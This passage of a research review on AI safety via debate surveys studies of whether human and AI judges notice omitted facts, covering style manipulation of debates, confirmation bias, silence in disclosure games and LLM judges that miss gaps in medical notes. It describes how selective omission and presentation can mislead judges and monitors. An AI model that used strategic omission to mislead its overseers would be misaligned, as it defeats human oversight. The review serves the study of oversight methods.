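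None of these experiments varies what a debater may omit or whether the opponent knows about it. The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits came closer, but both debaters had the same information. A direct test with language models would give one debater a decisive record, give the opponent the same record in only half of the debates, and count how often the judge sees it. The difference between the two halves would measure how well an informed opponent can substitute for a debater's honesty.

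### Do judges allow for what they have not heard?

Even if an opponent raises the missing fact, the judge has to give it the right weight. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about four detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both could use all the facts in the story and were told not to invent any. In most debates, Liu and colleagues changed how one side presented its case, for example by making its speeches longer or filling them with jargon.

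These changes moved verdicts towards the altered side, whether that side was right or wrong, by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study had too few participants to establish the effect of any single kind of change. It may also overstate how much an ordinary change in style matters, because Liu and colleagues kept only altered debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge.

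Only about 30% of participants correctly identified which side had the altered style. Of those, 48% chose that side, compared with 63% of the rest. Participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. This doesn't prove that looking at physical evidence made them more accurate, since better judges may be more likely to look at it.

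Speaking order appeared to matter too. Participants identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side with the truth spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. However, the order was fixed for each story, and there were only four stories, so the stories themselves could explain the difference. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment, the AI judge instead favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing of models. Repeating a debate in the opposite order, as Kovařík and Carey suggest, would be useful, at least as a check on the judge.

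Both sides in Liu and colleagues' study had the same evidence, so the study tests how evidence is presented, not whether it is withheld. It bears on the assumption that the judge will decide correctly once the relevant facts have been stated. Black and Hunter's system satisfies that assumption by computing the verdict, and in the main debate theorems the judge settles only a small final question. The participants in Liu and colleagues' study, by contrast, had to weigh two whole cases against each other.

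A judge who suspects that something is missing can also look for it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied whether people do this well. In their main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. They saw an answer from GPT-4 and could then research it online. Half also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research.

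The guidance gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Access to outside sources did not make them reliably suspicious of the one case they had heard. The experiment did not test how people respond to strategic silence, because the adviser had no instruction or incentive to hide anything, but it does show that the freedom to investigate cannot be treated as a substitute for disclosure.

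In an earlier experiment by the same team, GPT-3.5 alone answered 75% of the questions correctly. People who could consult it reached 69%, and people who also read its arguments for both possible answers reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's own score. Reading one short argument for each side therefore did not help people do better than they would have by always accepting the model's answer. Recchia and colleagues note that they did not test debates with several rounds.

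*Verification Required* measures more directly how AI receivers interpret silence. Mahmud and colleagues recorded each receiver's adjustment for silence, which is how far below the average it estimated the facts that a sender had omitted. In games with 12 facts, every model's estimates were at least slightly below average. In games with 24, the adjustment was between −0.02 and 0 for Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, so these models made almost no allowance for silence, or even judged the omitted facts slightly too favourably.

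These receivers resemble the trusting judges in the disclosure models and many of the people in Jin and colleagues' experiment. But making no adjustment for silence may be right for some facts, because the senders wanted receivers to estimate some facts accurately and had to pay to state any fact, favourable or not. A receiver would have to work out why a sender was silent before deciding how suspicious to be.

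AI judges can miss omissions even when given the complete source. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied the notes that AI systems write from recordings of medical consultations. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with an intact note and a flawed one. The flawed note left out a fact in 298 pairs and contained an added or altered fact in the other 202. The judges read a transcript of the consultation and scored each note.

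Eight designs of AI judge gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when it contained an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Different wording, repeated votes and automatic prompt optimisation did not make the judges usefully better at finding omissions. People may be less prone to this weakness, since Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

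Fox and colleagues made their deletions deliberately, but not to win an argument, so their study tests the detection of omissions rather than the choice to withhold. It is relevant to the suggestion that a sceptical judge can take the place of an honest speaker, because a judge cannot infer anything from an omission it has not noticed.

*Verification Required* and the medical study leave open what a judge does after recognising that a statement is selective. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gave AI fact-checkers a separate verdict for such statements. Besides "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information", they could answer "conflicting", which their instructions defined to include claims that are literally true but omit context that would change the impression. The paper reports that AI judges under-use verdicts that favour neither side. Judges who are asked only who won a debate do not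 have such an option.

Changing the judges' task worked better than telling them to look for gaps. In Fox and colleagues' most successful methods, the judge first lists the facts that the transcript establishes, then checks whether each one is in the note. A version that does this in a single prompt found 36.9% of the omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of intact notes. A version that checks each fact separately found 24.6% and raised false alarms on 2.7%. Both missed most omissions, especially when the note repeated the fact elsewhere.

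*AbsenceBench* (2025) found something similar in a simpler test, in which models had to identify the parts removed from a text. They did much better when a placeholder marked each gap. In a dialogue, a specific question can mark a gap in the same way, as when the surgeon's agent asks about pregnancy.

But a judge needs some way to know what to ask about. The medical judges had the full transcript, whereas a judge in a debate may have only what the two sides say.
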